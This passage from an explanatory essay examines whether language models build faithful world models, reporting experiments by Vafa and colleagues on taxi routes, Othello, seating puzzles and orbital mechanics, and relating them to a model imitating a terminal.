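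On a real terminal, creating and deleting a file changes the directory's last-modified time and adds to the shell's command history, so the test would have to leave out commands that display either. The first session also shows that the user has permission to write in the directory, so the prompt would have to state this for both users. Otherwise the model could have a good reason to make different predictions.

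To try their test on a map, Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride was written as a start and a destination, followed by directions such as "east" or "north". Two rides are in the same state if they have reached the same intersection and have the same destination. Some models were trained on the shortest routes and others on random walks through the streets. Vafa and colleagues also tested the Othello models of Li, Hopkins and colleagues, one of which had trained on championship games. The table's last column shows how many routes or games remained valid when about one move in ten was replaced with a different legal move, like a detour.

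| Training data | Compression | Distinction | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Random taxi routes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Random Othello | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |

Without detours, all four models produced valid routes or games at least 99% of the time. A probe could also read the current intersection from the shortest-route model with 91% accuracy. A user who asked only for ordinary directions would have had no reason to doubt that the model represented the map accurately.

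The compression test is very strict. For each pair of histories, it samples 30 continuations and fails the pair if the model rejects even one that it accepted after the other history. A route can contain up to 100 directions, so one pair can involve about 3,000 predictions. If each prediction had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of differing between the two histories, about 95% of such pairs would fail. A model could therefore score 0.50 even if its map is mostly right.

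When Vafa and colleagues drew the map that the random-route model's directions implied, it contained impossible streets, some of which would have had to pass over others. They then added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors weren't just random.

In both settings, random training data gave the better result. Skilled players and drivers on the shortest route visit only some of the possible states, and usually reach them in sensible ways. The terminal sessions in tutorials and help threads probably have the same weakness, because people publish sessions that accomplish something. People rarely publish a session in which they create a file, delete it and check that nothing has changed. Random mouse movements helped to fix a similar problem with the close button in NeuralOS.

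Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave enough clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed. Its compression score, which measures this consistency, was 0.21. The eight models tested scored between 0.08 and 0.53, even though they could reason step by step. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show how current models would do, but the same method would work on those.

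### Enough of the board

A model might represent the state well enough for its usual task but fail to use it for other tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by teaching models new tasks from very few examples. For Othello, they gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the model on a small sample of games. They then checked whether it gave the same label to other games that had reached the same board, as a model that organized its knowledge by board should.

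The Othello transformer did no better at this than a network with no previous training, scoring 0.703 against 0.708, where 1 is perfect. It was worse at giving different boards different labels, scoring 0.624 against 0.843. This doesn't overturn the earlier experiments, which showed that Othello-GPT used its board to choose moves. The new model may also have learned the game less well than Othello-GPT, since the paper reports that about 90% of its moves were legal in one place and nearly 100% in another.

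The models seemed to group together boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one of the models to draw the full board, many of its drawings had discs of the wrong colour but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The researchers wrote that the model often recovered "enough of" the board to calculate what could come next.

Training creates a similar incentive for a language model that plays a terminal. It rewards the model for predicting the next piece of text, and tracking a file that users rarely mention again does little to improve those predictions. The model could keep enough of the file system to answer the usual next command but make mistakes when someone asks for a full listing. That would explain Neal's missing files, although nobody examined ChatGPT's internal activity during his session.

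Another of their experiments bears on the comparison between a simulator and the laws of physics. The researchers trained a model on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. They searched for a formula that matched the model's answers and found a different, nonsensical one for each of five groups of solar systems. A network that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

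According to the simulator account, getting better at prediction should push a model towards the rule that generated its training data. The orbit example shows that a model can predict extremely well without being able to use that rule on a new task. Similarly, a model imagining a terminal might print the right file through years of ordinary use without having one general rule for what `mv` does.

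But a failure on a new task doesn't prove that the model lacked the rule, because the extra training may not have drawn on whatever the model used to predict orbits. Users of an imagined terminal also don't retrain the model. They only type more commands, so the test with `touch a` and `rm a` is closer to what they would notice.
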